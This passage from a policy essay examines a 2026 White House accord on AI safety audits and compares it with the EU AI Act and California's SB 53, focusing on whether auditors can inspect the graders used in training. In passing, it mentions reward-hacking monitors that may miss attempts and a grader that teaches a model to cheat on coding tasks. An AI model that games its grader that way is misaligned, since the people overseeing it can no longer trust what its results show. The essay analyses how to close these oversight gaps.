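The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, could give outsiders that access. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page agreement has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
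- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce the controls, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

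Mascellino's account of the terms mentions neither graders nor training tasks. The reference to monitoring alignment during training gives an auditor a reason to ask about them, but a developer could define its controls more narrowly. The auditor might then confirm that a monitor for reward hacking exists without checking which attempts it missed.

The Accord also leaves open who can be an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that it doesn't define the necessary qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when an auditor judges controls it helped design. So two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly asks whether the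 independent evaluations that Anthropic allows will amount to meaningful oversight.

Adding graders to the audits would be cheap. At the earlier estimate of $240,000 per 300 tasks, inspecting that many at all six companies would cost about $1.4 million. Examining training logs as well would cost more. The main obstacle is permission, because the companies decide what their auditors see.

These audits would barely help rivals, which makes them easier for developers to accept. An auditor could check a leader's graders under a confidentiality agreement and publish only error rates. But Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers didn't sign, so even good audits would cover only part of the industry.

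### What European and Californian law require

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are binding, unlike the Accord. Xu and colleagues note that the two laws' disclosure rules have different recipients and purposes.

| | White House Accord | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the information | Auditors and a board committee | Regulators and companies that build on the model; a summary for the public | The public and the state's emergency office |
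| Closest it comes to graders | Monitoring of alignment during training | Documents on training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for | Reports on how the developer manages catastrophic risk |
| Penalty | None | Up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering graders. A developer must document its training process, its main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and what training data it used and how it selected them. The European Commission can request these documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. In reinforcement learning, a grader largely determines what a model is optimised for, so the Commission could reasonably ask how the graders work and how often they are wrong. But the Act doesn't mention graders, and a developer might try to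 satisfy it with a general description.

Providers of the most advanced models have further duties to assess and reduce serious risks. *AI Act Documents* describes the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice as one way to comply. In many cases the chapter calls for outside evaluators to test the model, but not to inspect the graders used in training.

California's law is narrower. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A grader that teaches a model to cheat on coding tasks would normally fall outside it. Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning probably would too, since it caused no such danger. Developers can also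 remove trade secrets from what they publish.

Neither law does much to help rivals build better graders. The disclosures published under California's law help outside researchers compare developers' safety promises but reveal little about training. The EU's more detailed documents go to regulators, who have to protect trade secrets. The Commission could make these documents more useful to researchers by asking every developer to report grader error rates in a standard format, then publishing aggregate figures without the tasks.
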